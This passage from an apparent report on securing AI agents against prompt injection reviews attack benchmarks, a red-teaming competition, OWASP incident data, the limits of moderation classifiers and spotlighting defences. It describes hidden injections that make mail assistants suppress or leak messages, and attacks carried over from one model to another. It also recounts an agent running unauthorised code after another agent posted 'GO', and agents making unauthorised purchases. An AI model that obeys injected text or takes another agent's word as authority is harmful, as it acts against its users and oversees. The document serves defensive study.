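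An agent can also create something that the original permission did not fully cover, a problem that *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) addresses. For example, the employee may allow the assistant to set up a shared folder for a project without specifying who can read it or whether other agents may add files.

Finally, agents may treat one another's messages as authorisation. During the OpenAI incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to permit this, wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as permission and continued. In an ordinary company, a similar mistake could occur if the attachment agent reported that a payment was "approved" and the mail assistant did not check who had approved it.

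### What narrow permissions cost

The argument for broad permissions is that it is hard to predict which tasks an assistant will be given. Parkinson and colleagues' programming assistant needs only read access to summarise issues in one repository. To repair a failing build, it must also be able to change code, and the next task may involve another repository. The broad token lets it do all three without interruption, but also exposes every private repository. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which instructions in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private ones. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the agent from repairing the build.

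Narrower access does not always make an agent less useful. When Zhang and colleagues listed exactly the permitted tools in the prompt, the models made far fewer unnecessary calls and still called the tools they needed as often as before. However, the researchers knew the right list for each request, which a firm usually doesn't. Sharma and colleagues compared protective systems on another set of tasks and found two that left almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, but one let the agent complete 37 percentage points more tasks than the other. The method a developer uses to narrow access can therefore matter as much as the amount of access removed.

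Many products handle the uncertainty by asking the user to approve actions. That works only if people pay attention. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. People also distinguish between actions, and in a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of software practitioners said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. But someone who approves nearly every request can easily approve a harmful one.

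Suppose the mail assistant sends 40 messages a day for the employee, and one in a thousand goes to the wrong person, or about one every 25 working days. If the employee spends ten seconds checking each message, preventing that mistake takes almost three hours, assuming the check catches it. This is probably a waste of time for price lists, but it may be worth it for signed contracts and payroll files.

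## How often attacks succeed in tests and in recorded incidents

The error rate of one message in a thousand is an assumption. A firm deciding what its assistant may do unsupervised would prefer measured rates for both deliberate attacks and accidental errors. The evidence on attacks comes from tests, in which people or programs try to redirect a model, and from public records of incidents. The two seem inconsistent, because some attacks succeed against almost every model in tests, but the records contain few successful injections.

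### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The tester decides what counts as an attempt and as a success. If the stranger's email makes the assistant search for the contract but not send it, a test that counts only sending the contract as a success will record a failed attack, even though the assistant did something nobody authorised.

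AgentDojo, the benchmark on which attention gates did so well, is a common test bed for such measurements. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published it in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a travel service and a bank. Each environment has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to a different account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives

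40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

test cases from 97 user tasks. In each case the attacker's text sits in data that a tool returns while the agent works on the user's task. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated environment to see whether the bill is paid and whether the attacker has any money, so the result doesn't depend on another model's opinion.

The same run also gives the utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. This share can be low even when the attack success rate is low. A mail assistant that stopped work whenever it saw a suspicious message would score zero on both measures, and any stranger could block the employee's daily summary by sending one odd email. Comparing utility under attack with utility on the same tasks without an attack shows how much the attack, or the defence, disrupts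 normal work.

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. It takes few resources to run and allows fair comparisons between models, but it becomes outdated as developers train against similar attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of their cases. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts each attempt to the model or defence. The two kinds of test can give very different results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that adaptive attacks have got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. AgentDojo can be used for either kind of test, so two AgentDojo scores are comparable only if the attacks were the same.

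### One attempt and many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts it is over 99%. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a 1% success rate is little protection against a stranger who keeps trying.

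But real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that Anthropic model, released in late 2025, on a benchmark of very strong attacks. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions, using the success rate for one attempt as p.

| Attempts | Chance of a success by the formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
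| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Part of the reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half the scenarios in a test, and 2% of attempts succeed in the other half. The average rate is 1%, and the formula applied to that average predicts success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts in each. The actual figure is about 43%. The formula overestimates success in this way whenever p varies between scenarios. Attempts also resemble one another, so a model that has ignored one version of a message will probably ignore a slightly different version.

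An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, which raises the chance of success. The software also draws each token at random, so the same message may fail today and succeed tomorrow. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many did not succeed again. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to what happens after a hundred, so it is better to measure that directly.

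### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition that was a much larger test than AgentDojo and had people as the attackers. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and UK and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

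The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 involved agents with various tools, 15 involved programming agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. One scenario closely resembles the mail example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

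The attack also had to remain hidden, meaning that the assistant's final reply could not mention the injected instructions or the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users mostly read only the final reply, and the full log of an agent's actions is usually too long to check. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed the attack.

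The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and programming agents (2.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, compared with 8.5% against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more for resisting attacks than the model's general ability.

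These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Participants could look at a model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and every try counted as an attempt, whether or not they submitted it. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but the same successes amount to 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Success rates also differ widely between scenarios, which a firm can't see from each model's average. At least one attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the models' scores (the other four came from a trial round). With about 12,000 attempts spread evenly across scenarios and a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula would predict at least one success in roughly 80% of scenarios. The actual share was 35%, so the model was evidently weaker in some scenarios than in others.

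Attackers in the competition knew far more than the stranger in the mail example would. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would first have to find out, for example, what tools the assistant has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not study longer exchanges, in which an attacker could react to what the agent does.

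Requiring attacks to stay hidden lowers the published success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks stayed hidden. An attacker who wants the contract may not care whether the employee finds out afterwards. The published figures are thus an upper bound for hidden attacks, but they are lower than the rate of harmful actions.

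To see whether attacks carry over between models, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful ones against all the competition's models and two others. Of these, 2.5% worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against the Chinese model Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had broken Opus worked against every other model at rates between 44% and 81%, but none that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on one model and use it on a weaker one without trial and error on the target. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

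The models in the competition date from 2025, and most ran with reasoning switched off. In the replay, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Newer models

For most major models, developers publish a system card that reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. These cards now usually include results on prompt injection, and those from 2026 show a large improvement.

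In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. These tests may overstate Astra's resistance because they use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also trains its models against. OpenAI therefore had Gray Swan test Astra as well, using 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were still a fixed set that the attackers had not adapted to Astra.

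Another OpenAI test measures whether an agent follows instructions from other agents. During a browsing task, the agent finds a message board whose posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another new OpenAI model, had a failure rate of nearly 3% against indirect injection, about 14 times Astra's.

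Anthropic has published results with and without safeguards, the protections that a company runs around a model. The following figures come from Anthropic and the technology news site VentureBeat.

| Model and setting | What the percentage measures | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browser | Successful attacks, from an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
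| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, programming | Success on a single attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The safeguards helped in every row, but an older, weaker set would have reduced the first row's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Safeguards also help less when an attacker can keep trying. By the formula, lowering the rate from 8.0% to 1.4% reduces the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts only from nearly 100% to about 76%. The formula overstates both chances, but the measured results in the second row show the same problem.

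Results also vary greatly with the setting. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 often succeeded in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a programming environment, even without safeguards. The 7.03% rate for Opus 4.8 could mean that the newer model was more vulnerable in programming or that it faced a stronger attacker, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, gives that model's rate in programming as 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

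Claude Opus 5 has the best result so far, from the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% rate looks better than Astra's 8.5%, also after 15 attempts, but the two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards.

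Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate could still be above zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes one time in twenty. Real attackers will also look for situations the testers did not think of.

PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against these attacks, claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. If that is true, Gemini has become much more resistant since the competition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. But PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its own test as the hardest, and its claim also means that at least one attack succeeded.

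### What the incident record contains

Incident records show some of what has gone wrong outside tests. OWASP first used them in the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP's team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI-related harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

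Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten, as in earlier editions. But Infosecurity Magazine, citing OWASP's document, reports that it would not have made the list based on incidents alone. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh and was among the most frequent risks in the incident data.

Prompt injection could stay in first place because OWASP gives expert votes more weight than recorded incidents. If OWASP scored both on a scale from 0 to 1, a risk with the highest vote and no recorded incidents would still get 0.75. A risk with the most incidents could overtake it only with a vote score above two-thirds. The first place therefore mostly reflects expert opinion, which may well be right, but many of the experts work on defending against this threat, and some sell protection against it.

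The security company Invicti (2026) quotes OWASP's statement in the document that the places where the vote and the data diverged "taught us more than the agreements did". For injection, OWASP explains that teams fight it hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates a danger that well-run teams already spend a lot of money to contain.

### Why there are so few recorded injections

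The number of recorded injections is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that someone notices and records as injections. OWASP's explanation concerns the share that succeed, but the count could also be low because few people try or because most successful attacks go unrecorded.

Good defence is a plausible explanation for the low number of recorded incidents in the best-protected products, given results like those for Opus 5. It is less convincing for other products, because many organisations use older or weaker models, and the replayed attacks succeed easily against some of these. If attackers were trying hard everywhere, the less careful organisations should be having many incidents. Spending on defence shows that teams are worried, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they have stopped.

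The view that attacks are still rare has better support. The scans of the public web found very few instructions that aimed to steal secrets, though they did not cover private mailboxes. EchoLeak had no known victims. Criminals may also have little reason to change methods while ordinary phishing, which targets people instead of models, still works.

Poor recording probably matters too. An employee would have nothing to report after an attack as well hidden as those in the competition. Even when someone does notice, the record may describe only the effect. If the mail assistant sent the contract to the stranger, the firm might report a leak of confidential data without ever finding the email that caused it. Vulnerability databases list flaws rather than victims, so EchoLeak's single entry doesn't show how many companies, if any, lost data.

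The evidence fits a mixture of few attempts and incomplete records better than it fits consistently successful defence, though this is a judgement. The best test would be a count of blocked attempts from the companies that run large mail and AI services. The count would be high if defences were succeeding and low if there were few attackers.

Excessive agency is different because it can cause damage without an attacker. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, commenting in the announcement by OWASP (2026), sees the clearest agreement between votes and incidents on this risk. This may be because damage such as a deleted database is easy to notice and its owner has good reason to report it. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though each task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an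 unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When the models also received a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

A low number of recorded injections is weak reassurance for a firm with a mail assistant, because it depends on what attackers currently choose to do, and they can change that much faster than the firm can redesign its system. Whatever explains the low number, OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit in advance what the model can do and where its outputs can go.

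## Why content-policy classifiers and toxicity scores do not address these threats

A firm with a mail assistant may already run a content-policy classifier, which sorts text into forbidden categories such as hate, violence or self-harm. The classifier would almost certainly let the stranger's polite email through, and so would a more accurate one.

### From a text to a score

Moderation usually works in three steps. The application sends a text x to a classifier. For each forbidden category c, the classifier returns a score s(x, c) between 0 and 1, which expresses its confidence that the text belongs in that category. The application then blocks the text if

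s(x, c) ≥ τ(c) for at least one category c

where τ(c) is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more forbidden text but also blocks more harmless text.

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation classifier for text and images. In its documentation, a still from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. The classifier can also flag a reply that refuses a harmful request if the reply discusses the harm. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals and not to block text automatically, and warns that thresholds may need adjusting when it updates the underlying model.

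Llama Guard, a family of open language models from Meta, does the same job by reading a message and writing "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories the message violates. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a developer gets a score by taking the probability of the model's first token as the probability that the message is unsafe. *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists the 14 categories of a 2025 version, which the table shows beside OpenAI's 13.

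| Subject | OpenAI's service | Llama Guard 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence and weapons | Violence; graphic violence; advice on violent illicit acts | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate and harassment | Harassment; threatening harassment; hate; threatening hate | Hate |
| Sex | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
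| Self-harm | Self-harm; intent to self-harm; instructions for self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Other crime | Advice on illicit acts | Non-violent crimes |
| Other subjects | None | Defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; elections; code interpreter abuse |

A toxicity score covers less, estimating only how rude or abusive readers would find a text. The best-known source is Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also scores insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and sexually explicit language. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that it will close at the end of the month and that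 users will get no help moving to another service.

These tools make mistakes even at moderating content. In Meta's tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of forbidden replies and wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable ones. At those rates, if 10 replies in 1,000 were forbidden, it would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 109 acceptable ones. Meta's test set may contain more borderline text than ordinary office mail, so a firm might see fewer false alarms. In seven other languages, the model caught 43% of forbidden replies and wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable ones.

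### The same words from two people

The employee and the stranger may ask for the contract in the same words. A filter that receives only the text gives the same result for both requests, so it either blocks the employee or lets the stranger through.

A larger model, more training data or a different threshold can only change which of the two mistakes the filter makes. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. If the filter blocks the request with probability q, it wrongly stops the employee with probability q and wrongly admits the stranger with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

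Real messages are rarely identical, so a filter can sometimes do better. Across a whole collection of messages, its false-alarm rate plus its missed-attack rate is at least 1 − TV, where TV is again the total variation distance, here between the texts that authorised people write and those that attackers write. If attackers write in a recognisable way, TV is close to 1 and both error rates can be low. But attackers choose their own wording, and the minimum combined error rises as they write more like ordinary colleagues.

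Knowing who wrote the text isn't enough to identify an injection, either. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to an address. If the user wants a summary, the sentence is just content to summarize. If the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence from the same author is a legitimate command. Chang and colleagues therefore classify text as an injection only in light of the user's task and the system's policies.

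Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the missing information using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to this theory, content alone doesn't show whether a flow of information is appropriate. One also has to know who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it may be shared. For an agent, the sender is whoever made the request, and the terms are what the user has authorised.

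The stranger's email may name the recipient and the document. It can also claim to come from a colleague and to have the employee's approval, but the text can't prove either claim. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, the right response to the same email depended on whether the user had asked for a reply or only for a summary.

Whether a text is acceptable and whether an action is authorised can thus combine in four ways.

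| | Authorised action | Unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable text | The employee has the assistant send a client the contract | A stranger politely asks for the contract and the assistant sends it |
| Unacceptable text | The employee has the assistant forward a threatening letter to the police | A stranger's message makes the assistant send threats to a customer |

A perfect moderation filter would let the contract go to the stranger and would block the letter to the police. It would handle the client and customer cases correctly, but only because the text in those cases happens to be acceptable when the action is authorised and unacceptable when it is not.

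The Llama Guard categories that sound closer to security have the same limitation. The privacy category covers sensitive personal information that could endanger someone's safety or finances. A personnel file might well trigger it whether the request came from the head of personnel, who is allowed to read the file, or from a colleague who isn't. The code interpreter abuse category covers attempts to gain higher privileges by exploiting a flaw, but an attacker can instead persuade the assistant to use privileges it already has.

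### When a filter receives more than the text

The argument so far applies to filters that receive only the text, but some classifiers receive more. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that Llama Guard 4 receives a conversation with each message labeled User or Agent, and judges only the last message. To judge an agent's reply, it also receives the user's message, which helps with moderation because a reply such as "twice a day" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

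But the format has no label for emails, web pages or tool results. A developer who wants Llama Guard to check the stranger's email has to mislabel it as a message from the user or the agent.

OpenAI's service can also check the arguments of tool calls and the results that tools return, but not tool descriptions, where attackers can hide instructions too. It still scores the arguments and results against the same 13 categories. The call that sends the contract contains an address, a short message and a file, none of which is hateful or violent.

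Developers can also change what the classifier looks for, for example by rewriting Llama Guard's categories. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model released by OpenAI in October 2025 that labels text according to whatever policy it receives. A firm could write a policy that forbids sending contracts to outsiders unless the employee has asked for it. But the classifier could apply this policy only if it also received the employee's request.

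The classifier in *AlignSentinel* (2026) receives both the text to be checked and the instruction that governs the task, such as the employee's request for a summary. It uses both to decide whether the text contains an instruction that fits the request, one that conflicts with it, or no instruction at all. The table shows what each further piece of information adds.

| What the check receives | What it can now tell apart | What it still can't tell apart |
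| --- | --- | --- |
| The text | A polite request and a threat | The employee's request and the stranger's |
| Also a reliable record of the author | The employee's request and the stranger's | A document to summarise and one to carry out |
| Also the user's task | A document to summarise and one to carry out | A file the employee may send and one the employee may not |
| Also the proposed action and the employee's rights | A file the employee may send and one the employee may not | A deliberate request and a slip by the employee |

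One way to test whether a product checks authorisation is to keep the text fixed and change only who sent it or what the user asked for. If the result changes when it should, the product is at least partly an authorisation check, whatever it is called. A result that never changes indicates that the product evaluates only the text.

Such a check depends on an accurate record of who wrote each message and what the employee typed, which the harness has to supply. Even then, a trained classifier will sometimes misjudge a case. Ordinary code that compares an address with a list of permitted recipients doesn't have this problem, though someone has to keep the list correct.

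### Moderation models in a test of agents

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much two moderation models help against indirect injection. Its benchmark has 56 attack scenarios and 40 tasks for command-line agents, such as fixing a bug, setting up a service or organising files. Of the attacks, 11 aim to leak data, 13 to alter data without permission, 12 to gain higher privileges, 10 to damage the system or disable its safeguards, and 10 to bring in compromised software. The attacker's text is in something the agent is likely to read while working, such as a file or a command's output.

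GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. A separate program checked for concrete traces, such as altered credentials. Without defences, the average attack success rate across 19 models was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program. Success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% according to the judge, and no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

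More capable models were not always safer. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5 often mistook the injected instruction for a required step and carried it out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work might not have noticed the attack.

To compare defences, the researchers picked 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and tested five models.

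| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | Replaces any text that Llama Guard calls malicious with a placeholder | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | Does the same with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing | Has the agent's own model rewrite each text without commands | 41.9% |
| Delimiters | Marks where each text came from and tells the agent not to obey it | 25.7% |
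| Explicit instructions | Tells the agent to follow only the user's task, and repeats this after every result | 14.3% |

Each guard model cut the attack success rate by about a quarter, and explicit instructions cut it by about three quarters. We would expect this from the same-text argument, because the guards received each passage without the user's task, while the agent had both and could detect that a passage was unrelated to the task. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because the guard models had 8 billion parameters, but the lowest attack success rate with explicit instructions, 1.4%, was for an agent with only 4 billion.

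However, the comparison doesn't show how well ordinary moderation scores would have done, because the researchers did not use the guards' own categories. They prompted each guard to answer in one word whether the text was an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour. Ordinary scores might well have caught fewer attacks, since lowering a version number or adding a line to a settings file fits none of the usual categories, though Qwen Guard's jailbreak category might have caught some. The guards might also have done better with a question closer to the ones they were trained on.

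The figures have other limits too.

- The researchers chose the 10 tasks because attacks on them often succeed, so a fall from 58.2% to 14.3% can't be carried over to the whole benchmark.
- For four of the five models, explicit instructions, delimiters and paraphrasing ran on only seven of these tasks. The other three were less vulnerable in the full benchmark, which probably made the guards look better by comparison.
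- The judge misses successful attacks. In a sample that people also reviewed, it missed 24 of the 60 runs that they considered compromised. The sample included many difficult cases on purpose, so the judge probably misses fewer overall, but the true success rates are likely to be higher than the published ones.
- All the main results come from one simple harness. The researchers replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack in two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models. Only 22.4% succeeded again.
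- The lowest rate in the full benchmark, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is not evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut that model's runs short.
- The attacks were a fixed set, not adapted to the defences.

Explicit instructions also affected how useful the agents were. With them, the share of tasks the judge counted as completed fell by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

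The researchers also tested two controls that restrict which commands an agent may run, adapted from the research systems Progent and CaMeL. Neither measurably reduced the attack success rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under the control adapted from Progent.

This finding may be weaker evidence against authorisation checks than it seems, because many of the 20 attacks needed only small changes to files, which the tasks themselves often required. A rule that allows the agent to edit files can't stop such an attack unless it also specifies which changes the task needs. Nguyen and colleagues limit the finding to their own adaptations, which had to interpret free-form commands.

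Training the agent's model to resist injections worked better. SecAlign, which does this for Llama models, reduced the injection success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% in a small model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in a larger one. The larger model is the one that often replied to emails when the user had asked only for a summary, so its lower rate doesn't mean that it does only what the user authorised.

### What moderation catches and how its scores can mislead

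Moderation does help when the harm is in the text itself. If a stranger's message makes the assistant write threats, a filter on outgoing mail can block them regardless of who asked for them, because nobody is authorized to send threats through the firm's assistant. The same is true if an injection makes a support bot insult customers or an agent write a fraudulent letter.

Results also depend on whether the filter checks inputs or outputs. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering inputs prevented more violations than filtering outputs but also led to more refusals. Against injections, an output filter has the advantage of catching abusive messages even when the instructions behind them were mild. However, the harness has to wait for the output filter's result before it sends anything, and OpenAI's service returns scores for a reply only once the reply is complete.

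Attackers can also target the filter itself. Meta warns that Llama Guard may be vulnerable to prompt injection because it, too, is a language model. Meta refers developers to a separate product, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect such attacks.

A good moderation score can therefore mislead a buyer even if it is accurate. Suppose a vendor's filter catches a share r of all harmful text. Let a be the share of injections that contain or produce such text. If the filter rarely catches other injections, it stops about a × r of all injections.

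If only 5% of injections ask for forbidden content, a filter that catches 99% of such content stops only about 5% of injections. Raising the filter's catch rate from 69%, Llama Guard 4's rate on English, to 99% would stop another 1.5% of injections. The 5% is an assumption, and the true share in business mail is unknown. But Khodayari and colleagues found that few of the instructions planted on the public web asked for forbidden content, which suggests the share is small.

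Buyers can easily miss the difference between moderation and security when vendors call both "safety". A low toxicity score shows that a model is polite, but a polite model can still send a contract to the wrong person.

Products that do target injections can have a similar problem. Chang and colleagues point out that a low attack success rate on one benchmark may reflect a narrow range of attacks, and that thousands of test cases may cover only a handful of types. They described attacks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden and whether it comes from a trusted source. Across nine benchmarks, 13% of possible pairs of properties never occurred. A buyer could ask a vendor whether its test includes the same text from people with and without authority. Without such cases, the score can't show whether the product can tell the two sources apart.

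### What theory does and does not rule out

Two theoretical papers show that filters have limits even when they only have to recognise forbidden content. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why filters that judge a text by its meaning can fail.

Their first reason is that no filter can be right about every program a model might write. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes unlimited memory. But in practice, too, it is hard to find out what an unfamiliar program does.

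Filters also have difficulty with coded text. If a model can encode its output and the recipient can decode it, any harmless-looking message might be a forbidden one in code. A filter required to stop forbidden content in every possible code would have to block either everything or nothing. This assumes that the model can use any code it is asked to, and that the filter lacks information about which codes the recipient can read.

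Finally, someone can obtain harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. The person has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits the danger. But Glukhov and colleagues note that a tool such as an email interface may also combine permitted outputs into a forbidden result. For example, the mail assistant opens a file, attaches it to a draft and sends the draft, and no single step looks wrong.

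*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to solve and have no known shortcut. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the faster filter doesn't. The paper also proves that for any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter does more computation than the model.

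These theorems rule out a guarantee, but a filter without one can still catch a lot of forbidden text. Ball and colleagues show that models of this kind exist, and they acknowledge that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. They do not show that any model in use is like this, or how often real filters fail. They still conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which follows from the theorems only if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model.

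Both papers' theorems concern whether a filter can recognise forbidden text, not whether a request is authorised. A filter that recognised every forbidden text would still let the stranger's request through. The same-text argument needs no cryptography and no assumptions about what the model can do, but it no longer applies once the check receives the missing facts. The check can then decide whether the contract may leave the firm without interpreting the message, by looking up who made the request, whether that person may send this file and whether the address is permitted.

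Glukhov and colleagues recommend this kind of approach. They want developers to treat the problem as one of computer security and control access according to which users and sources they trust. These rules would keep the contract from going to the stranger's address even if the request were in code, but they would not stop someone from hiding the contract's contents in an ordinary-looking message to a permitted recipient.

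## Marking untrusted text and detecting injected instructions

A harness can usually identify text from outside because it fetched that text itself. It can mark the text for the model, or pass it through an injection detector, which is a model or rule built to recognise injected instructions. Unlike a toxicity score, both methods target injected instructions, such as a stranger's email telling the model to send a contract outside the firm. But both are probabilistic, so they make such a leak less likely but don't rule it out.

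### Marking text from outside

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of marking methods called spotlighting. In each of the three versions, the harness changes outside text in a recognisable way. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. The table shows what happens to a harmless sentence from an email.

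| Method | What the harness does | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delimiting | Puts symbols before and after the text | `<<The meeting is on Friday>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a symbol | `The^meeting^is^on^Friday` |
| Encoding | Converts the text to a standard code, here base64 | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaXMgb24gRnJpZGF5` |

Delimiters are the weakest of the three methods because they mark only the start and end of the text, and an attacker who knows them can include them in the injected text. Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout the text, and the harness can pick a new random one each time. Encoded text doesn't look like an instruction until the model decodes it.

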